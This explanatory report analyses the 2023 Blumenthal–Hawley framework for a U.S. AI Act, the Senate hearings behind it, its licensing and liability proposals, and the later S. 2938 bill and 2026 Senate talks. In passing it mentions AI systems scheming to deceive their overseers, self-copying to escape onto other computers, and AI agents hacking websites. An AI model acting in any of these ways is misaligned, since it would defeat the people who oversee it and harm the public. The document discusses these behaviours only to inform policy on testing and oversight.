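# The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework for a U.S. AI Act and its private right of action

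## What the framework is and the Senate hearings that produced it

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act is a short outline for a federal law on artificial intelligence, written by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. In 2023 Blumenthal was chair and Hawley was ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The framework proposes that companies building powerful or high-risk AI should need a government licence, that a new independent federal body should oversee those companies, and that people harmed by AI should be able to sue. The senators announced it on 8 September 2023, though the name of the file posted by Blumenthal's office includes the date 7 September. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint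 for real, enforceable AI protections" (quoted by lawyers at Covington on the firm's blog Inside Privacy, 2023).

A blueprint like this has no legal force. A bill contains the exact wording that would become law if both houses of Congress passed it and the president signed it, so its drafters have to settle whom it covers, what counts as a breach, what the penalty is and when the duties begin. Blumenthal and Hawley left nearly all of that open. For instance, they write that companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" should register with the oversight body, and they give GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, as an example. They don't make clear whether a model half as capable would also be covered. The senators never introduced the framework itself as a bill, though parts of it reappear in separate bills from 2023 to 2026.

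### The five headings

The framework opens with "Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body". Under such a regime, a company must get the government's permission before it goes ahead. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave the example of a driver's licence in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), the official record of the September hearing. The duty to register falls mainly on developers, the companies that build AI models, while other duties fall on deployers, the companies that use AI. If a bank runs its telephone helpline on GPT-4, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. One company can be both, as Smith said Microsoft was.

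Under "Ensure Legal Accountability for Harms", the senators ask Congress to make AI companies liable through enforcement by the oversight body and through private rights of action. A private right of action is a statutory right for an injured person to sue without waiting for a government agency. It would let a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake sue the responsible company herself, where a federal AI law might otherwise leave her to complain to an agency and hope that it acted.

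The senators also want Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Section 230 is a provision of a 1996 US statute that shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. At the first hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, gave the example that if someone slanders you on a billboard, you can sue that person but not the billboard company. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and witness, answered that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it. A chatbot composes its own sentences, rather than displaying what a user wrote as a social network does. Marcus later added that nobody knew for certain whether Section 230 covered such systems, which fits the senators' use of the word "clarifying".

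The other three headings are "Defend National Security and International Competition", "Promote Transparency" and "Protect Consumers and Kids". For national security, the senators call for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries, and countries that grossly violate human rights. Under transparency, developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, providers would watermark deepfakes or mark them by other technical means, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. To protect consumers, companies using AI in high-risk or consequential situations would install "safety brakes",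 including notice when AI makes a decision about someone, particularly an adverse one, and a right to human review. Read literally, the framework gives this right to the companies; the senators plainly mean the person affected, but a bill would need to correct the wording. People would also control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

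### The three hearings

Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice from his Senate floor speeches. He held the hearing because Congress, he said, had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. Senators of both parties shared this regret. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, recalled that Section 230 had freed a young industry from liability and said he did not want to repeat the mistake. Hawley was harsher in September, saying that Congress had handed social media to the largest corporations in the world, which went on to experiment on children, and that the result was "nearly an unmitigated disaster".

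Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did not accept the comparison. He told the May hearing that ChatGPT is a tool one person uses alone to produce text, and that the text harms the public only once it spreads by other routes, such as social media. His point is fair for election misinformation, the subject under discussion, but has less force for harms that arise in the conversation itself, such as the bad medical advice and encouragement of suicide that Marcus had described at the same hearing.

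The witnesses agreed that government should act but disagreed about how. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Marcus wanted a safety review before any release to a very large public, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, and a monitoring agency with the power to recall products. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked instead for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the danger is greatest, rather than for the technology itself. When Graham asked her whether the country should have an agency for the technology, she said she didn't think so, although she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for one. Senator Mazie Hirono raised the main difficulty with Montgomery's approach, which is that the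 same tool can write a joke or material for election fraud, so sorting tools by use may not work. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework draws on both approaches, covering general-purpose models, whatever their use, as well as models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

It is hard to say how much of the framework came from witnesses. Blumenthal told the September hearing that he could tie its proposals to specific comments by Altman and others. But in his opening statement in May, before any witness had spoken, he called for testing, disclosure of known risks, access for researchers and liability for harm, and warned against another Section 230. A witness's influence is clearer on licensing, which Altman raised minutes after Blumenthal's statement had left it out. Even then Blumenthal was wary of a new agency, warning that companies would "run circles around" regulators who lacked money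 and scientific expertise. Hawley expected the industry to end up controlling any agency, and asked why Congress did not just let people sue.

By the second hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed "some kind of regulatory agency", and the two senators had introduced a narrower bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Four days earlier the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed them and called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He wanted this hearing, as he put it in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the day, to move from general principles to real laws. He then read out the rules on which he saw the two parties converging:

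- licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development;
- testing and auditing by outside parties or, preferably, by the new body;
- legal limits on some uses of AI in elections and in nuclear warfare;
- transparency, including watermarks, labels and data access for researchers.

Six weeks later most of this list came back in the framework. The limit on nuclear uses did not.

In July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a six-month study with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that nobody can find through Google or in textbooks, and the study found that existing AI tools could supply some of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces. This was a forecast by the head of a company that sells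 such models, and he distinguished it from what the tools could already do. He asked for compulsory safety tests before release and for public money to improve the tests, because the science of measuring a model's dangers was at an early stage. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran them.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and a professor at the University of Montreal, supported licences, independent audits and liability. He also wanted research on defences against AI systems that escape control, since some people will ignore any rule. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted the law to require companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists to build biological weapons. A company could bring a system back only after showing that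 the system would not break the rules again. Russell argued that no agency could match the industry's spending on building AI, but that a company facing ruin from a recall would spend its own money on understanding its systems.

The framework includes incident reporting but not mandatory recall. The reporting provision probably came from the July hearing, where Blumenthal observed that aviation has a system for reporting accidents while an AI company could keep an alarming discovery to itself. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether they would favour a duty to report. He also asked them about safety brakes, meaning the ability to shut down an AI system that was spreading out of control. Smith used the term similarly in September, comparing a safety brake to the circuit breaker in a house. The framework's examples of safety brakes, however, are notice and human review, which protect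 a person who has been refused a loan but do not stop a runaway system.

The third hearing took place on 12 September, four days after the announcement, so its witnesses were commenting on a published text. In the hearing notice, *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2023), Hawley said he wanted policies that would put American workers and consumers first. Smith warmly endorsed the framework, including its licences, and said it deliberately did not try to answer every question. His main suggestion was to add more about the benefits of AI, especially in public services. William Dally, chief scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, accepted that high-risk uses might need licences. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned against "half measures" such as transparency without liability.

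The two company witnesses disagreed about export controls. Dally argued that no country controls a chokepoint in AI. He said that if foreign customers could not buy American chips, they would buy others, programmers would write software for those chips, and the lead would pass abroad. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, though his argument does not depend on it. Smith replied that a company or a country has to decide how it wants its technology used, and that preventing abuse was "the best reason in the world to lose some business". He suggested a compromise in which chips could go to a doubtful country if a trusted, licensed company ran them in a secure data centre and knew who its customers were. The framework has no such detail, as the senators name the countries and the kinds of goods but leave the exact limits to be decided later.

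The framework also does not directly address mass unemployment, which Blumenthal had called his biggest nightmare in May. He conceded this at the start of the September hearing, but near the end he said that the framework "very much focuses on treatment of workers". The earlier remark is the accurate one, since the framework mentions employment only when it requires the oversight body to monitor and report AI's effects on employment.

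### The timetable and Kennedy's doubt

According to Inside Privacy, Blumenthal told a Connecticut news outlet that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023. On 12 September he went further and spoke of achieving legislation by then, though he corrected "we hope" to "I hope, at least". He said he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and had circulated the framework to invite criticism. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was due to hold a private forum with technology executives on 13 September, which Blumenthal described as complementary to his own work.

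John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the subcommittee, did not think the Senate could keep to such a schedule. He said most senators knew little more about AI than that it might make life better if it did not make life worse first. They were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked deliberately designed, and he expected "baby steps". One such step was his bill with Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, which would require companies to tell consumers when AI had generated what they were seeing and who owned the system. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told the witnesses that any statute would have to define exactly what it regulated.

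Kennedy judged the Senate more accurately than Blumenthal did. The year ended without the law Blumenthal had hoped for, and work on the framework's subjects went ahead piecemeal. One example was a separate bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections, which Hawley had introduced with Senators Amy Klobuchar, Chris Coons and Susan Collins on the day of the hearing.

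## The licensing regime and the independent oversight body

The licensing scheme takes up five sentences of the outline posted by Senator Blumenthal's office, and the public database appears under a later heading. Put in working order, the steps are these:

1. A company with a covered model, whether general-purpose or for high-risk situations, registers with the oversight body and hands over information about the model.
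2. To get a licence, the company maintains four programmes: risk management, testing before release, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and the reporting of adverse incidents.
3. The body may audit companies that are seeking licences.
4. The body enters models and serious incidents in its public database.

The senators do not define any of the four programmes or specify what information a company must register. Read literally, the framework lets the oversight body audit only companies "seeking licenses", so it could no longer audit a company once it had licensed it. This is probably a drafting mistake, since a body that collects incident reports would want to follow them up, but a bill would have to fix it.

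The body would also cooperate with other enforcers. The senators suggest "considering" whether to give state attorneys general concurrent authority, which would let Missouri's attorney general, for example, act against a company in breach without waiting for the federal body. Blumenthal and Hawley had both been attorneys general of their own states, and Blumenthal told the September hearing that they had "a deep and abiding affection" for the office's powers.

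The body's staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules. These are meant to prevent capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, and the "revolving door" through which officials leave for jobs at companies they used to supervise.

### Registration, permission and refusal

The senators refer to both registration and licensing without explaining how they fit together. Registering only requires a company to give the government information, which is a much lighter burden than waiting for a licence. Registration is probably meant as one step towards a licence, because the heading refers to a "licensing regime" and the second sentence lists registration among the licensing requirements. But a drafter who wanted a weaker law could create only a register and still claim to be following the first sentence.

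A larger gap is that the framework does not specify when the body may refuse or revoke a licence. All four conditions concern the programmes a company maintains, not what those programmes find. If a company's tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company would still meet the testing condition, and the framework would not oblige the body to refuse it a licence.

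Witnesses at the May hearing had offered ways to fill this gap, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's published record. Altman wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He also wanted independent experts to check the results, and his plan included the power to revoke a licence. Marcus proposed a safety review based on a "safety case", in which the developer argues to qualified outside reviewers that the model's benefits outweigh its harms. The framework requires testing but sets no pass mark and includes no power to revoke a licence.

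The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University raised a related point in a short, mostly friendly response. The government has to define what it means by safety, responsibility and harm before it can license AI companies. CSET offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of past accidents, as a starting point. The database would help with harms that have already happened, such as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, but less with the nerve agent, where a licence is meant to prevent the first case.

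At the September hearing, Hartzog argued that companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking exercises that leave harmful business models in place. He called such checks necessary but insufficient and wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems, such as emotion recognition, should exist at all. His criticism applies to the four licensing conditions as long as a company can meet them by having the right departments and documents.

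### Who would need a licence

Senator Ossoff pressed witnesses at two of the hearings to define what a law would cover. In May, Altman gave him two options. The easier was to require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, or calculation. Altman warned that this threshold would have to change, and might have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. Models would need a licence if they could do certain things, and he gave two examples off the cuff: manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create novel biological agents.

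According to Senate Judiciary Committee records, Ossoff asked in September whether the company would need a licence to train a model, sell access to it or put it to use. Smith answered that it should mostly be "a license to deploy". He compared the system to civil aviation, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing aircraft before United Airlines can fly it. The government would likewise certify a future "GPT-12" before its release. Training would not need permission, although a developer might have to tell the oversight body when a training run began and ended. Ossoff also asked whether Microsoft would need the licence to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model itself would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter.

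Dally wanted to regulate AI by application. He would strictly regulate uses such as deciding on a medical procedure, where a model can kill a patient, but mostly leave alone uses such as controlling a building's temperature, where a model can at worst waste some power or leave people uncomfortable. He thought regulating the creation of models was impractical because people who could not build them in the United States would build them elsewhere.

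The best test for these proposals is Smith's own example of an academic who builds a small, cheap model and releases it as open source. The model does four things well, compared with GPT-4's ten thousand, but one of the four could help someone create a virus that spreads around the world. Many people now call such a model open-weight because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it.

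A compute threshold misses this model because it took little compute to train. A capability threshold covers it, and Altman's own example of biological agents fits it exactly, but someone first has to discover the dangerous skill. Altman wanted to leave open-source developers and individual researchers alone if their models were less capable, yet a regulator can't know that a small model lacks such a skill until someone has tested it.

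Smith's licence to deploy would also apply if the law treats publishing the weights as deployment. His comparison with aircraft would not fit that case, however, because the FAA can ground a certified aircraft that turns out to be dangerous. Dally pointed out that even a very large model fits on a big USB drive, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The regulator would therefore have to judge the model correctly before licensing its release.

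Dally's rule is least effective here because a person who wants to make a virus won't apply for approval, as a hospital would for its medical system. His other safeguard, keeping a human between a model's output and any grievous harm, also fails because the human intends the harm.

As a partial answer, Smith proposed building safety controls into the data centres where open models run. Ossoff later asked how anyone could know about a small model on a device that was no longer online. Hartzog agreed that there were limits to what anyone could know, and worried that trying to track every model would require surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

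Of these proposals, only a capability test before the weights are released would address Smith's example, and even that works only if the developer obeys the law. The framework as written might not cover the model, because a model with four skills is hardly general-purpose and nobody has yet used it in a high-risk situation when the academic releases it.

### Support and objections

Microsoft was the clearest supporter. Smith called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", though not sufficient for every problem. He wanted every agency that enforces the law to learn how to assess AI, so that the Food and Drug Administration, for example, would remain responsible for approving drugs designed with AI's help. Blumenthal agreed that existing agencies would keep their rules and that the new body would adapt some of them and add others. Smith may still be right, but Microsoft can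 afford a licensing process more easily than most of its competitors, so support from companies with less to gain would be more persuasive.

In May 2023, Senator Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. OpenAI's Altman replied that he supported licensing only for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, and not for what models could do at that time. Blumenthal and Hawley nevertheless gave GPT-4, a model already on sale, as their example of what the regime would cover.

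Nvidia's Dally was more reserved about licensing. He could accept stricter licensing in high-risk sectors, with lighter rules or none elsewhere, and he wanted AI tools to be widely available and "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". Nvidia benefits from having many developers because it sells chips to anyone who trains models, while Microsoft benefits from less competition among developers.

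Market concentration was also the main worry about licensing in general. Marcus, who supported an agency, warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it", while the public gets little more than the appearance of regulation. Blumenthal likewise said that rules can help big companies grow and shut out competitors. Altman replied that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that small companies, open-source projects and independent researchers should have room to work. He conceded in the same answer that a smaller model can still cause great harm. The hardest trade-off in the scheme is that exempting small developers would protect competition but also leave the academic's virus model unlicensed. Giving every model a light, cheap capability test, and requiring a full licence only for those that fail, would ease this conflict, though it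 would still burden a university laboratory more than Google.

Montgomery doubted that a new agency was needed. She argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that the country should not delay action on present harms. Senator Coons answered that those regulators lacked resources and many of the statutory powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed. Her point about delay still has some force, because a new body would need staff, rules and probably years before it issued its first licence. Coons's reply shows only that the existing agencies would also need help from Congress.

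The framework's conflict-of-interest rules respond directly to the fear Hawley raised in May, that industry would capture an agency. The framework does not address Blumenthal's concern from the same month that an agency would lack the money and expertise to keep industry from outmatching its scientists. It contains no budget, no source of funds and no provision for hiring scientists at salaries that could compete with OpenAI's.

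### The 2025 bill for an evaluation programme

Blumenthal and Hawley have come closest to turning this part of the framework into law with S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which they introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. It includes definitions and penalties, and it settles several of Ossoff's questions.

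The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The senators chose a compute threshold, which Altman had called easiest, over the capability threshold he preferred. The Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Altman had warned that any compute threshold would have to change, and this is a slow way to change it. Smith's small virus model falls far below the threshold, and the bill has no separate category for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

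Each covered developer must take part in the programme and hand over what the Secretary requests, which may include the system's code, training data, weights and details of how it was trained. A developer may not deploy its system until it has complied. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, and the definition expressly includes open-source releases. The ban therefore would not stop a company from using a model internally. The fine for refusing to take part, or for deploying anyway, is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

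The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by "red teams", experts who imitate skilled criminals trying to make a system misbehave. The tests would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control, weaponisation by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. Some of the definitions are very broad. Under a literal reading, a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions is a loss-of-control scenario, which would include many ordinary software faults.

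After the tests, the developer gets a formal report on the risks. The bill does not require the developer to wait for the results before releasing the model, and it gives the department no express power to stop a release if the results are bad. A company could apparently take part, hand over its weights, learn that its model could help to build a weapon, and release the model the next day. In this respect S. 2938 is weaker than a licence, though its penalties are far more definite than anything in the framework.

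The senators seem to have intended the programme as a first stage. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing requirements, certification and possibly a new agency. The Secretary would then have to update it every year. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for managing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people in most tasks and could escape their control. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

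The bill omits much of the 2023 design. A cabinet department would do the testing, whereas the framework called for an independent body. The bill also has no public database, no conflict-of-interest rules and no role for state attorneys general. Classified testing makes some secrecy unavoidable, but the bill would give consumers and outside researchers much less information than the framework promised.

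### The 2026 letter and the rival draft

The Senate sent S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. As Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and systems, and wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly voiced fears about their own products, and several other bipartisan proposals were gaining attention that week.

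House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

Senate leaders were meanwhile working on a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) identifies the negotiators as Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. S. 2938 was waiting in Cruz's committee while he negotiated this alternative. The negotiators had published no text, so everything known about their draft comes from aides, a lobbyist and other people close to the talks.

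According to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026), the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, with a role for the federal courts. Stan reports that the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

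A licence would require an official's approval before a company could release a model, whereas the draft, as these reports describe it, would let the company release the model unless an official blocked it. This avoids the queue that critics of licensing fear, but the government has to learn about a danger in time, so the negotiators' dispute over who would run the safety tests matters a great deal. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. Unlike S. 2938, the draft would at least let the government stop a dangerous release. But it would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, and would probably miss a small model with one dangerous skill.

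The draft would also override (preempt) state AI laws. The framework, by contrast, suggests that state attorneys general might share in enforcement. Congress could do both by replacing state rules with a federal rule and letting the states enforce it, but the reports describe no such arrangement in the draft. How much state law the draft would displace depends on which laws the final wording covers.

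On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the bill as the most likely vehicle for action that year but reported disputes over how far it should go. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. S. 2938 also has little time left, because any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 has to start again.

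## Liability through private lawsuits and agency enforcement

Liability, unlike a licence, applies after a model has hurt someone, although the prospect of paying may also make a company more careful before release. In the three-sentence accountability paragraph of the outline from Senator Blumenthal's office, the senators ask Congress to let both the oversight body and private plaintiffs hold AI companies liable when their models or systems "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms". They also ask that "enforcers and victims" be able to go to court over new harms that existing laws do not reach, and that Congress clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Finally, they ask for direct bans on nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, the production of child sexual abuse material with generative AI, and election interference.

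### What the paragraph covers

The first sentence appears to describe a general right to sue AI companies, while the second appears to address only gaps in existing law. Drafters could therefore use the text to support either a broad law or a few narrow changes.

The three classes of harm also differ in how much existing law covers them. Civil rights statutes apply whether or not a company uses AI, as Montgomery of IBM pointed out at a May 2023 hearing. If a bank discriminates in granting credit because it relied too heavily on an AI tool, the bank is responsible. Privacy is harder because the United States had no national privacy law, as Senator Ossoff noted at the same hearing, so a bill would have to define what counts as a breach.

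The third class, "cognizable harms," is close to circular, because a cognizable harm is a kind of injury that a court will recognise and remedy, such as a broken leg or a ruined reputation. Suppose a chatbot gradually persuades a lonely man to stop seeing his friends. If courts don't already recognise that as an injury, a statute that allows suits over "cognizable harms" won't help him unless Congress names that harm in it.

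The framework also leaves unclear who could be sued. It refers to "A.I. companies" in one sentence and "companies and perpetrators" in the next, and "perpetrators" would include the person who typed the request for a deepfake. Altman similarly told Senator Durbin in May, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, that companies like his bear a lot of responsibility for their tools, but that users and the businesses that build products on top of those tools do too.

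Of the three bans, the one on election interference would be the hardest to write because it touches political speech. In September 2023, Dally of Nvidia told Blumenthal that AI-generated content is speech and that banning it would set a dangerous precedent, so he preferred disclosure. Smith of Microsoft did not think the First Amendment protected the Russian government, but he would rather relabel an altered video of a presidential candidate than take it down. Hartzog wanted clear prohibitions on deceptive political advertisements but was also nervous about banning all forms of speech. The senators' framework refers only to "election interference", without specifying what content would be banned or whether labeling would be enough.

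In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) joined the civil-society groups Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center in calling for "bright-line rules". His own list of practices to prohibit included emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing. None of these is among the senators' three bans. Unlike a right to sue, a ban on emotion recognition would apply before anyone could show an injury.

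### Getting into federal court

A ban does not by itself allow a victim to sue. The leading case is *Alexander v. Sandoval*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 2001. Martha Sandoval sued Alabama because the state gave its driving test only in English. Federal regulations under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, but the Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations because Congress had not given them that right. Judges may not create a private remedy without evidence that Congress intended one, even if it would be sensible.

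The Court also found little sign of such an intention in laws that focus on the regulated party rather than the people it might hurt. The framework's licensing conditions take this form because they require developers to run testing and risk programmes. If Congress enacted those conditions without mentioning private suits, someone injured by an untested model almost certainly could not sue under the federal law over the missing test. She might still cite the missing test as evidence of negligence in an ordinary state-law case. The senators' reference to "private rights of action" is therefore important, and a bill would have to repeat it.

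Even an express right to sue may not be enough, because the Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to have standing, which includes having suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a car dealer's credit check had wrongly flagged Sergio Ramirez as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. He sued for a class of 8,185 people whose files at the credit bureau TransUnion carried the same kind of alert. The Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages for TransUnion's careless procedures. The statute let the others sue too, but no business had seen the errors in their files.

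In an example from the May hearing, Senator Klobuchar's staff asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. A voter who went there and missed the election would have a concrete injury, but one who ignored the tweet probably would not, even if Congress promised every recipient $1,000. A woman shown in a sexual deepfake is in a much stronger position, because the Court looks for a close likeness to injuries courts have long recognised, such as damage to reputation and the exposure of private matters. Hardly anyone could show a concrete injury from a company's failure to register a model.

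Congress could avoid the standing problem by letting people bring some claims in state courts, which do not have to follow the federal rule. Government enforcement also avoids it, because the government can enforce its own laws without finding an injured individual. This is a good reason for the framework to have two enforcers. The oversight body could punish a breach before it hurts anyone, and private plaintiffs could seek compensation when it does.

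### The case for private suits

Hawley made the proposal near the end of the May 2023 hearing, as his alternative to an agency that industry might capture. He wanted Congress to create a broad federal right of action, including class actions, for anyone harmed by generative AI, such as people who received medical or election misinformation. When Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?", Hawley replied that no federal right guaranteed them access to court. Altman thought that many existing laws already allowed such suits, but he agreed that clearer laws would be a good thing.

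A person injured by a chatbot could sue under state law, though the rules varied between states and were largely untested. Altman had been less sure of this earlier in the hearing. When Senator Graham asked whether he could sue OpenAI if its tool harmed him, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise but that companies should have clear responsibility. Graham had described a mother who told a social media company three times that people were using its app to bully her child. The company did not respond, the child died by suicide, and the mother could not sue. All three witnesses agreed that they did not want this to happen with AI.

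Hawley argued mainly that the threat of litigation would change companies' incentives. He called it "a powerful tool" and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion suit. Private plaintiffs also don't need an official's permission to sue, so they can act even when an agency is short of money or too friendly with the industry.

Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, wanted both private lawsuits and agency enforcement. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the September hearing, he called private rights of action "as well as Federal enforcement" very important. Later that day he cited the Federal Election Commission as an example of weak federal enforcement, saying it was often "a lot less than fully effective" in policing campaigns. He concluded that an AI oversight body needs strong powers, sufficient resources and the will to act. But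 the same example also supports private suits, because an agency that Congress has given powers and money may still lack the will to use them.

Hartzog made a more general case for liability. He warned against "half measures" such as transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles and giving individuals more control, each of which companies can adopt without giving up a profitable practice. If software rejects a job applicant because it misread her facial expression, transparency gives her an explanation, but the company has little reason to change the software unless she or an agency can take the company to court. Hartzog therefore wanted companies to owe people duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, backed by "strong liability rules". He also wanted courts to treat a badly designed AI system much like any other defective product.

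This is a strong argument against relying on audits and disclosure alone, but a weaker one for private suits in particular, because an agency can also impose liability. In the same testimony, Hartzog asked Congress to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) more staff and money. He also warned against protections that leave people to look after themselves. He was referring to consent buttons, but lawsuits also depend on individual effort. An applicant has to discover that software rejected her, find out whose it was, and persuade a lawyer to take the case.

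### Objections and replies

Marcus gave Hawley the most direct answer in May, saying the plan would "make a lot of lawyers wealthy" and would be too slow, because litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways it would. Marcus was open to lawsuits but did not want to depend on them. So far, events have favoured Hawley on speed. One of the best-known chatbot cases, discussed below, went from complaint to settlement in about 15 months, while three years have passed without Congress enacting the framework.

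Cost is a more serious problem, for plaintiffs as well as companies. Senator Klobuchar raised it in May when she discussed AI systems that use local journalism without paying for it. She said newspapers could already sue over copyright, but small ones could not keep up if they had to sue constantly. Class actions spread the cost over many people, and lawyers may work for a share of the winnings. Neither helps much when a person's loss is small or unusual, so the framework would still need its public enforcer.

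Courts may also disagree. Marcus feared that people would often not know which laws applied, and he had told Durbin that companies might have to train separate models if each country or state had its own rules. He was talking about regulation, but conflicting verdicts could put companies in a similar position. For example, juries might find one chatbot unsafe for answering a medical question and another unsafe for refusing to. The risk of such conflicts is a better argument against leaving everything to the states than against a federal right. Under one federal statute, judges would be interpreting the same words, and the Supreme Court could settle their disagreements. But if Congress added the federal right to 50 sets of state rules, companies would face more uncertainty than before.

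Another worry is that liability will slow American companies down. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Republican Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). They were resisting new burdens on AI in general, not private suits in particular, but a large damages award could hurt a start-up more than Microsoft.

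Montgomery of IBM gave the best reply. She said that IBM had long wanted liability to depend on reasonable care, so that a company would pay only if it had not taken sensible precautions. Blumenthal said that a duty of care would fit a private right of action, and she agreed. Such a rule would still deter some useful products, because a company may have to spend heavily to prove that it was careful. But it would put most of the pressure on careless companies, as the senators want.

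### Section 230 and S. 1993

Section 230 covers only content that someone else supplied, so a service loses the protection if it is even partly responsible for creating that content. Many lawyers think a chatbot's maker is not protected, and Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection. Marcus's doubts were reasonable, though, because some AI products largely repeat or summarise what other people have written. Hawley thought the problem would be "easy" for Congress to fix.

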